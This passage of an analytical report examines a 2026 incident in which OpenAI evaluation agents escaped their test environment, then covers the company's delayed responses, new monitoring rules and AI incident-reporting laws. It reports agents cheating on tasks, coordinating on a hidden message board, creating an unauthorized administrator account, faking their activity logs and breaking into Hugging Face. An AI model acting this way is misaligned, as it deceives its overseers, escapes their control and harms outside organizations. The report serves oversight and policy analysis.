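OpenAI's explanation is that agents can misbehave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly" into existing categories of safety or security incident. The response to the July outage supports this. Staff opened a security incident, so they removed the intruder's access, fixed the flaw and told the vendor, as security teams do after a break-in. That procedure would not have led them to ask why one of their own models had broken in, or whether it would try again.

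The June decision is harder to explain in this way, because a network scan is among the most familiar events in computer security. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Marius Horatau attributes the incident mainly to ordinary failures, such as giving supposedly isolated agents a shared service with internet access. He also points out that the outage, not the June alert, finally led to a real investigation. He is right that standard security practice would have given staff enough reason to act. But to judge how serious the event was, they also needed AI expertise to recognize that the agents were cooperating and that training might make the next agents better at it.

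Another explanation is that important information never reached the people in charge. This has the best direct evidence, since OpenAI says its incident leaders did not know about the message board in early July. A team had seen agents using it in May, and the on-call staff had recognized it in June. If the leaders had known this, they would have had good reason to delay the restart. But this explains only the July decision, because the people who let the run continue in June did know about the message board.

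Staff may also have grown used to strange behavior that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI says that all leading language models sometimes cheat on their tasks, most often by finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and that finding a shortcut can even be what developers want. Scanning is also normal for an agent in a hacking test. NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals in similar circumstances. OpenAI has not said that its staff reasoned this way, so the parallel is only a plausible guess.

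The June responders certainly had a familiar explanation that was partly true. They established that the scan came from an evaluation and not from an outside attacker. Identifying the source did not make the scan safe, since the closed environment was meant to prevent agents in evaluations from scanning the network. Google's engineers had made a similar mistake with the smart speakers.

The last explanation is that stopping was expensive. OpenAI has published no figures, but stopping one evaluation run must have cost far less than the shutdowns that followed in July. Under the cost rule for setting thresholds, even a small chance of a serious break-in would have justified stopping the run. Stopping may still have been difficult. In July, OpenAI's responders took until the next day to fully block new ExploitGym runs, and in August the company was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations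 by type across the company. Staff who can't quickly stop one kind of work have an extra reason to decide that it can continue.

These explanations can all be partly right. The category problem and the missing knowledge best explain the July restart. A partly true explanation, perhaps along with habit, better accounts for the June decision.

### Allowing for hindsight

Readers of the timeline already know how it ended, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who are told an event's outcome think it was more predictable than people who are not. The timeline also leaves out the other alerts OpenAI's staff handled that summer. If they investigated hundreds of scans and only the one in June led to a serious incident, the June alert would have looked much less remarkable at the time.

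OpenAI's response, like the engineer's scan, should be judged by what staff knew or could quickly have found out. By late May, the team had seen a few agents break rules about communication and internet access. That justified telling the security team and closing the message board, but probably not stopping training altogether, since there was no sign yet of damage to anyone else.

The June 27 decision fails this test even without hindsight. Responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network, so at least two protections had already failed. Agents had also created an unauthorized administrator account in Artifactory on June 26. Responders found it the same day they examined Artifactory, July 5, so a similar search on June 27 would probably have found it too. OpenAI has not said whether anyone searched Artifactory at that time.

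Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from later runs that used a new route agents found after the repair. An earlier investigation might have led to the same quick repair and restart. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The headline of Constantin's article makes the stronger claim that they could have prevented the breach.

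The July restart is harder to judge. The staff who approved it may have believed that they had fixed the only serious flaw, and the repair did block the old route. Agents tried to reach outside addresses three times on July 6. All three attempts failed, but they showed that the agents were still trying. If anyone at OpenAI saw the attempts before the evaluations resumed, restarting was a mistake on the evidence available; otherwise, the mistake was restarting without checking for such attempts.

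After the incident, OpenAI reviewed records of its models' written reasoning and found that agents had tried to probe their surroundings more often as one of the training runs that produced the persistent model progressed. Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. Regularly counting these attempts could have revealed the increase before July, even if no one recognized the importance of any single event.

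### What outsiders could not examine

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. The company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings, but has not published their assessment of how staff responded. The investigation with Redwood Research was more independent, but it concerned the agents' behavior. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company beforehand not to assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned improvements.

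OpenAI also chose the period the investigators would cover, June 26 to July 13. That excluded the warning signs in May and the response after July 19. The June 27 alert fell within this period, but almost all the records they read were from July 7 or later. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before OpenAI published it and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the investigators' report, although the investigators said that any important removal would be marked in the text or mentioned at the start. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyze the records. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. These limits give little reason to doubt METR's account of what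 the agents did, but they mean that no outsider has published an independent account of what OpenAI's employees did.

OpenAI has not published what severity level the June alert received, how many other alerts its responders were handling, or whether they had authority to stop the run themselves. All three of its alerts in June and July fell on weekend dates, and the July 5 alert came during the Independence Day weekend. Without staffing records, nobody can tell whether the timing affected the response.

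### A 30-minute limit and new triggers

OpenAI has since expanded its use of programs that check the agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for breaking an important security boundary, page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

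The new rule requires staff to pause unless they can show that nothing is wrong, whereas in June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure will set triggers according to severity, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents and breaches of other organizations' security. It will also specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. In August, OpenAI was still developing the procedure and did not name the people who would hold these powers.

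The table compares OpenAI's decisions with what the rules would probably require, assuming that the time limit covers alerts from all its monitoring tools.

| Event | What OpenAI did | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden messages and internet access, May 26 | Has published no decision | Escalation, because both meet a trigger |
| Network scan, June 27 | Let the run continue | A pause, unless staff could show the alert was false |
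| Restart, July 7 | Resumed two days after finding the takeover | Approval by someone with the authority to restore service |
| Alert, July 19 | Began stopping runs after five and a half hours | A pause after 30 minutes |

On July 19, a pause after 30 minutes would have come about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. Whether a pause would have happened in the June case depends on what counts as a false alert. The monitoring tool correctly detected a network scan, and staff correctly identified its source. If staff can call an alert false once they find its source, they could make the same decision again. OpenAI could prevent this by defining an alert as false only if no agent crossed a boundary.

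OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left enough time to stop them. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so they should be expected to detect it. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's developers had not seen. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach.

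The company has not published the monitor's false alarm rate either. ExploitGym experiments in July launched tens of thousands of agents. If OpenAI ran 30,000 and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for 1 in 1,000, staff would have 30 needless alerts to investigate. Under the 30-minute rule, they would have to pause a lot of harmless work or start finding reasons to call alerts false. At 1 in 10,000, they would have three needless alerts, and the rule would probably be workable.

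OpenAI may also be able to reduce the number of alerts by changing the tests. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those tasks may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Removing the impossible tasks would remove one of the agents' main reasons to cheat, but they would still be able to cheat.

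### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their models had been given internet access by mistake. *Agentic containment escapes* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the models at Anthropic and Meta were in simulated security exercises, but a wrong setting let them act against the real systems of unrelated organizations. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to defeat several protections to reach the internet.

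The severity of such an event should depend on what the agents reached and did there, because the affected organizations experienced an unauthorized intrusion whatever its cause. The cause matters mainly for preventing a repeat. A company might grade the event too low because the cause is ordinary, since a setting is quick to correct and the model may have treated everything it attacked as part of the exercise.

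A monitor that looks for agents trying to get around a boundary may not raise an alert if staff forgot to set one. The simpler trigger from the opening example, an agent under test contacting a machine outside its environment, would cover both kinds of case. It requires an accurate list of the machines that belong to the environment, kept separately from the network settings so that one mistake does not disable both the barrier and the alarm.

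Kennedy concentrates on what went wrong technically. His account does not establish whether Anthropic or Meta noticed its own case sooner than OpenAI noticed its, or what severity either company assigned. All three companies eventually told the public, but that is weak evidence about their calibration, because a company can fully disclose an incident after misjudging its severity at the time.

### Whether the later response went too far

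OpenAI became more cautious, which fits the earlier prediction about first serious incidents. Besides the July shutdowns and the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, it disclosed more incidents, which Kennedy lists. Agents had obtained unpublished information from an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics, used a German software wiki as a message board, and uploaded 53 user-supplied images to outside websites. OpenAI also told several US agencies that its agents had tried to get information from them.

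The broad shutdown on July 20 was justified. OpenAI had tried a narrow repair two weeks earlier, and the agents had found another way out within two days. OpenAI did not yet know how far the agents had got, and it could restore network access later. Stopping the persistent model and its derivatives also made sense, because the behavior had developed partly in training and might have carried over to them.

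The two-week training pause is harder to judge. OpenAI had found that training could reward agents for exploiting their surroundings, which gave it a reason to check its other models before continuing. But those models had not broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has not published what the pause cost or what it found in that time. The pause could have been an overreaction or could have prevented another incident.

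The later disclosures do not look excessive either. An attempt to get information from a government website may do little damage, but the people who run the site can check for harm only if they know about the attempt. Telling them causes OpenAI some embarrassment but little other harm. The 30-minute rule is more likely to be an overreaction. If OpenAI published how many pauses the rule caused, how long they lasted and how many proved unnecessary, outsiders could begin to tell whether the company had corrected its threshold or lowered it too far.

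## Incident reporting thresholds in AI law

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI told the public about the break-in at Hugging Face. California's law on reporting AI incidents had been in force since January, but a state official later testified that the break-in fell below its threshold. Legislators, like AI developers, had to set a threshold without knowing what the first warning signs would look like.

The California law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

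1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce such behavior, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

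A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

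The definition in the act's whistleblower chapter is slightly different and also includes weight theft that damages property. Gomez and colleagues quote that wording in their stress test of escalation rules, but the reporting duty is narrower. If thieves stole a model's weights and ruined the company without hurting anyone, the theft would fit the whistleblower definition but not the weight-theft category that developers must report.

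### Deadlines in three states and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, though the three states' reporting deadlines differ. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three define a critical safety incident identically.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
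| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that have signed it | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |

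California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer in New York therefore can't gain time by delaying its determination, whereas a company can under the US rule for disclosing material cybersecurity incidents.

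California's was the relevant state law in the summer of 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start of the duty to publish a safety framework.

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so it would not normally cover a developer testing an agent.

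Article 55, which is more relevant, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns "without undue delay" into the deadlines in the table. Each runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

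The code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks and stolen model weights, even if no one is hurt. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the code would arguably have required a report by July 25. Whether EU law applied to the tests is a separate dispute.

### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

Three of California's four categories clearly do not fit the break-in. Nobody reported a death or injury, which rules out the categories for weight theft and loss of control, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for the third. OpenAI would have had to report the same attack if it had caused $1.1 billion in damage, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But developers often learn the size of the damage last, and by then other people usually know about the incident too.

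The remaining category, deception, has several elements, and an event must satisfy all of them.

This reporting threshold applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, wrote in July that this was possible but uncertain, because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. In August, the independent investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. This strengthens the case for deception because faking logs is harder to explain as mere persistence in solving a task.

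One element requires that the agents did so to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. This is the easiest element to establish, because the closed environment was a control and the agents took over an internal service to get out of it.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure whether models could exploit software flaws, so Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met. Their reading of the statute is better than the one in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

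The hardest element to apply is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible harm, and that a break-in with limited financial damage is far less severe than an event with mass casualties. But the attack showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate against a real company without anyone directing them. A developer that had thought this very unlikely should have raised its estimate of the risk. The statute does not specify a baseline for the risk or how large the increase must be, so careful lawyers could disagree about the same facts.

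Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the law applied, but on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative committee that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". He testified more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, and before the independent investigators published theirs, so he had less evidence about deception than the public has now. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

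The difference between "unclear" and "did not meet" affects whether developers report similar incidents. A developer that is unsure whether an incident meets the threshold will probably report it, since a short confidential report takes little effort and a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to file one. A developer that knows the state found that a break-in did not meet the threshold has much less reason to report a similar one.

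A report might not have been very informative anyway. California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, such as how hard the environment was to escape, how long detection took and whether the company had seen similar events before. Answering the last question would have revealed the warnings in May and June.

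The reporting deadline would also have mattered. OpenAI found the takeover of its internal service on July 5. If the takeover had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the agents first took data from Hugging Face. Even a report filed by July 8 would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and acted within those three days.

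State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 set a 72-hour reporting deadline and defined reportable incidents to include a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the break-in well. But the bill also required that the event demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and a similar requirement causes most of the doubt under SB 53. Wiener is probably right, but SB 1047 would still have left some room for argument.

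### Ten incidents and eight criteria

A rule can fail in one case, such as the break-in, without being badly designed. A few months earlier, Gomez and colleagues had stress-tested their escalation rule for more general weaknesses. For each of their ten incidents, they asked whether the rule would have triggered, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

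An assessor applies the rule's eight criteria in order. The first two ask whether AI was a cause and whether the event is outside the rule's scope, as military uses may be. Under the third, some events are escalated immediately, whether or not anyone has been harmed: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. These events resemble the diseases that governments must always report to WHO. The assessor then groups the event with earlier ones that share a cause, grades the harm on a five-point scale, and checks whether it is spreading across borders or is irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses.

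| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Users generated sexualized deepfakes of people without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot use was linked to psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
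| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police disrupted an alleged plot to make ricin | Discard |
| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| A developer allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

"Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, and "alert" means other countries should at least hear about it. The rule discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and it discarded the targeting systems because existing regulations exclude military uses. It discarded the school shooting because AI was a possible means of detection rather than a cause. That result is defensible for an international rule, but it means a developer's failure to escalate, the error that matters most for calibration, would not count as an AI incident.

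Two of the five escalations are less certain than they appear in the table. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each reached no higher than level 3 in any single category of harm, and the rule requires level 4. Gomez and colleagues escalated them after grouping many small events, but they acknowledge that their scale has no method for adding up harm across categories. Other assessors might have stopped at level 3. The researchers were also testing their own rule on incidents they had selected, so the results can't be read as a success rate.

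They found four design patterns that cause existing laws to miss incidents, and these findings depend less on how well their own rule performed.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer can see that someone has copied its model's weights, but not what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry: developers see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it, while those who could assess the harm never see the event that led to it. They identify SB 53's deception category as the only trigger in the two laws that clearly requires no harm. (The five-day deadline in the EU's code is another, but the code is voluntary.)

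Laws also tend to treat each event separately. At its peak, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5, and SB 53's reference to "a single incident" leaves no obvious way to count the images together.

Some thresholds are impractical to test. To decide whether an event breached EU obligations on fundamental rights, an engineer would have to know all those obligations and recognize a breach in her logs. California's figures are much clearer, but they exclude a wide range of harm. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both of the state's thresholds, 50 serious injuries and $1 billion in damage.

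Finally, reporting laws are written for incidents that begin and end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This ongoing pattern has no start date, so a reporting trigger based on harm would be met either permanently or not at all.

The Hugging Face break-in is a fairer test of the rule, because Gomez and colleagues finished their work before it happened. It should have qualified for immediate escalation under their criterion for loss of developer control. However, they had classified the coding agent that targeted a programmer as a loss-of-control case and given it only an alert, so even this outcome depends on what counts as losing control.

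### Triggers that need no harm

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm. Deception would be enough to require a report but no longer necessary. More generally, they want the duty to report to depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Events would qualify if they were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or showed that safeguards had failed.

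Their main argument is that SB 53 requires a developer to settle questions such as whether an agent was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, before it has a duty to report. The developer often can't answer these questions until someone has investigated, and officials need reports to answer them. The argument is persuasive, and it applies to any organization that makes its staff establish what an alert means before they may escalate it.

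Gomez and colleagues would require reports of events that have not caused harm only when three conditions are met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and its consequences. This would produce fewer reports than Arnold and Llerena's test, but it would also catch less, since few people who saw OpenAI's agents passing notes in May would have thought severe harm likely.

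Gomez and colleagues also propose combining small incidents that share a technical flaw, a model ability or a context, with a different time window for each, much as European banks must combine failures that share a root cause. For harms without a clear beginning, developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report when the rate rose well above its usual level.

That last proposal is a long way from practical use. AI companies describe psychological harm in different terms and publish figures only occasionally. Without common definitions, each developer would choose its own baseline, and a baseline that moves with recent experience can hide a steady increase in harm. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest starting with provisional definitions and measurable substitutes for vague legal terms, then revising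 them after trials on real cases.

OpenAI's timeline shows roughly when the main proposals would have required a report. The table counts only what staff knew at the time.

| Trigger | First known event that would probably have met it |
|---|---|
| SB 53, as the state applied it | None |
| Conduct that could breach another company's security | The link to Hugging Face, July 20 |
| Several events with a shared cause | The network scan, June 27 |
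| Loss of control without harm | Forbidden internet access, late May |

The earlier triggers look better here partly because of hindsight. Agents often break minor rules, and a reporting duty that covered the events in May would also have covered many that led to nothing.

Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports for such events, which let engineers deal with the problem first. They would reserve rapid reports for the worst incidents, and if preparing one would interfere with the response, a developer could send a simple notice and give the details later. SB 53 already requires some periodic reporting. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal for these summaries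 and for incident reports, which members of the public can also submit.

The word "any" weakens the duty because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. The duty could therefore discourage companies from making assessments. Arnold and Llerena would prevent this by setting minimum requirements for the assessments.

Legislators will probably need to change whichever triggers they choose. When critics said SB 53 had failed, Newsom's spokesperson replied that the law was designed to be updated. That is only partly true of the reporting threshold. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and the department can only advise the legislature. Arnold and Llerena want an agency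 to have limited power to revise the triggers by regulation. New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, though the office would still have to work within the statute's definition.

### The case against broad triggers

A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all of AI companies' cybersecurity incidents. None of the proposals above would cover all of them either, but the office would have to read every report submitted.

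The Frontier Model Forum gives the fullest version of the argument. It warns that vague definitions hide important reports among trivial ones and lead companies to interpret the same rule differently, so officials can't compare their reports. It also argues that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if officials expect a cause before anyone has found it, and that a duty to report doesn't give the government the ability to respond. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

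The volume of reports looks manageable if the law groups related events. If ten developers each filed 50 reports a year and an analyst needed two days per report, the work would take 1,000 working days, or about five full-time staff. European financial regulators already receive several times as many reports. Volume would become a serious problem if each misbehaving agent counted as a separate event, since roughly 1,200 of them used OpenAI's message board.

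Inconsistency is harder to fix. The national officials who decide whether to notify WHO had four written questions to guide them, but they agreed with experts only about half the time on hypothetical outbreaks that did not need reporting. "Unexpected" and "indicative of advanced capabilities" are at least as open to interpretation as "significant risk". But the break-in showed that SB 53's narrow wording has not produced agreement either. Precise descriptions of reportable events, such as an agent contacting a machine outside its test environment, would help more than a higher threshold.

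The right reporting threshold depends heavily on the receiving agency's capacity to respond. Suppose a report costs a developer $10,000 in staff time, and a serious incident would cost $20 million. If the agency has only a 1% chance of preventing that loss, a report of a serious incident is worth $200,000. The developer should then report any event with more than a 5% chance of being serious. If the agency can warn other companies, and so has a 10% chance of preventing the loss, the threshold falls to 0.5%. A state with few specialists can therefore justify fewer urgent reports than a well-staffed one, unless it passes them to others who can act. This calculation leaves out what officials learn from reports that could help them in future, which is the main purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather evidence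 when acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed.

The association's remaining worry is that companies will share less information voluntarily if that could reveal events they should have reported. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it in AI, and voluntary disclosure already misses some incidents. Mission Local reports that Reuters connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case from May, in which agents hijacked a German website. KQED noted in July that nobody in government could say how often other companies' models had escaped without anyone announcing it.

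A law with two levels of reporting would meet most of these objections. Developers would send a short notice or a periodic summary for events that caused no harm, and a full, rapid report for serious ones. When US regulators asked companies to reserve one disclosure form for material cybersecurity incidents, companies reported doubtful cases on another form instead of hiding them. AI developers might do the same if lower-level reports carried little risk of penalties or publicity.

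Without such a change, California's own statistics could mislead people. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If developers follow the state's interpretation, the summary could show few or no incidents for 2026, even though the governor's office counted dozens of cases that year of models escaping test environments and exploiting outside platforms. The low count would mostly reflect the definition of a critical safety incident.

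### Proposals and lawsuits since August

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, according to Fortune (2026). Under the request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

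This would close one gap, because it covers models before release and does not wait for injuries. But the definition depends on other companies' security, so it would probably have missed the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own network, unless officials read "could" very broadly. The quoted request is also for a duty to monitor, which helps the state only if developers must report what they find. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for the law but welcomed its acknowledgment that models can be dangerous before release. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calling for mandatory national safety requirements and promising to keep supporting state laws until Congress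 passes those requirements.

Newsom ordered state agencies that month to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch". The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would expand incident reporting, set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and be able to limit AI systems that design their own successors. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

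The governor's summary does not define an emergency or specify which further incidents companies would have to report. The two definitions depend on each other. A shutdown is far more disruptive than a report, so its threshold should be higher, but officials can order one only if they learn of the emergency in time. A 15-day reporting deadline would make an emergency shutdown nearly useless in a case like the break-in, where the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for less than three days. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

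California also sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit is consistent with the August testimony, because a company may be liable for causing an event that it had no duty to report. If the state wins, developers will have a reason to act on precursors that the reporting law does not cover, because a court could later treat them as warnings.

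Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

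Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests, The Next Web reported in October. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An attack by agents on a real company might not meet that definition, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meant its agents to leave the simulated environment. The exemption is harder to claim for a model that customers can already use. If the companies' interpretation prevails, the EU could demand reports about released models but not about unreleased ones, such as the research model that did most of the damage in July.
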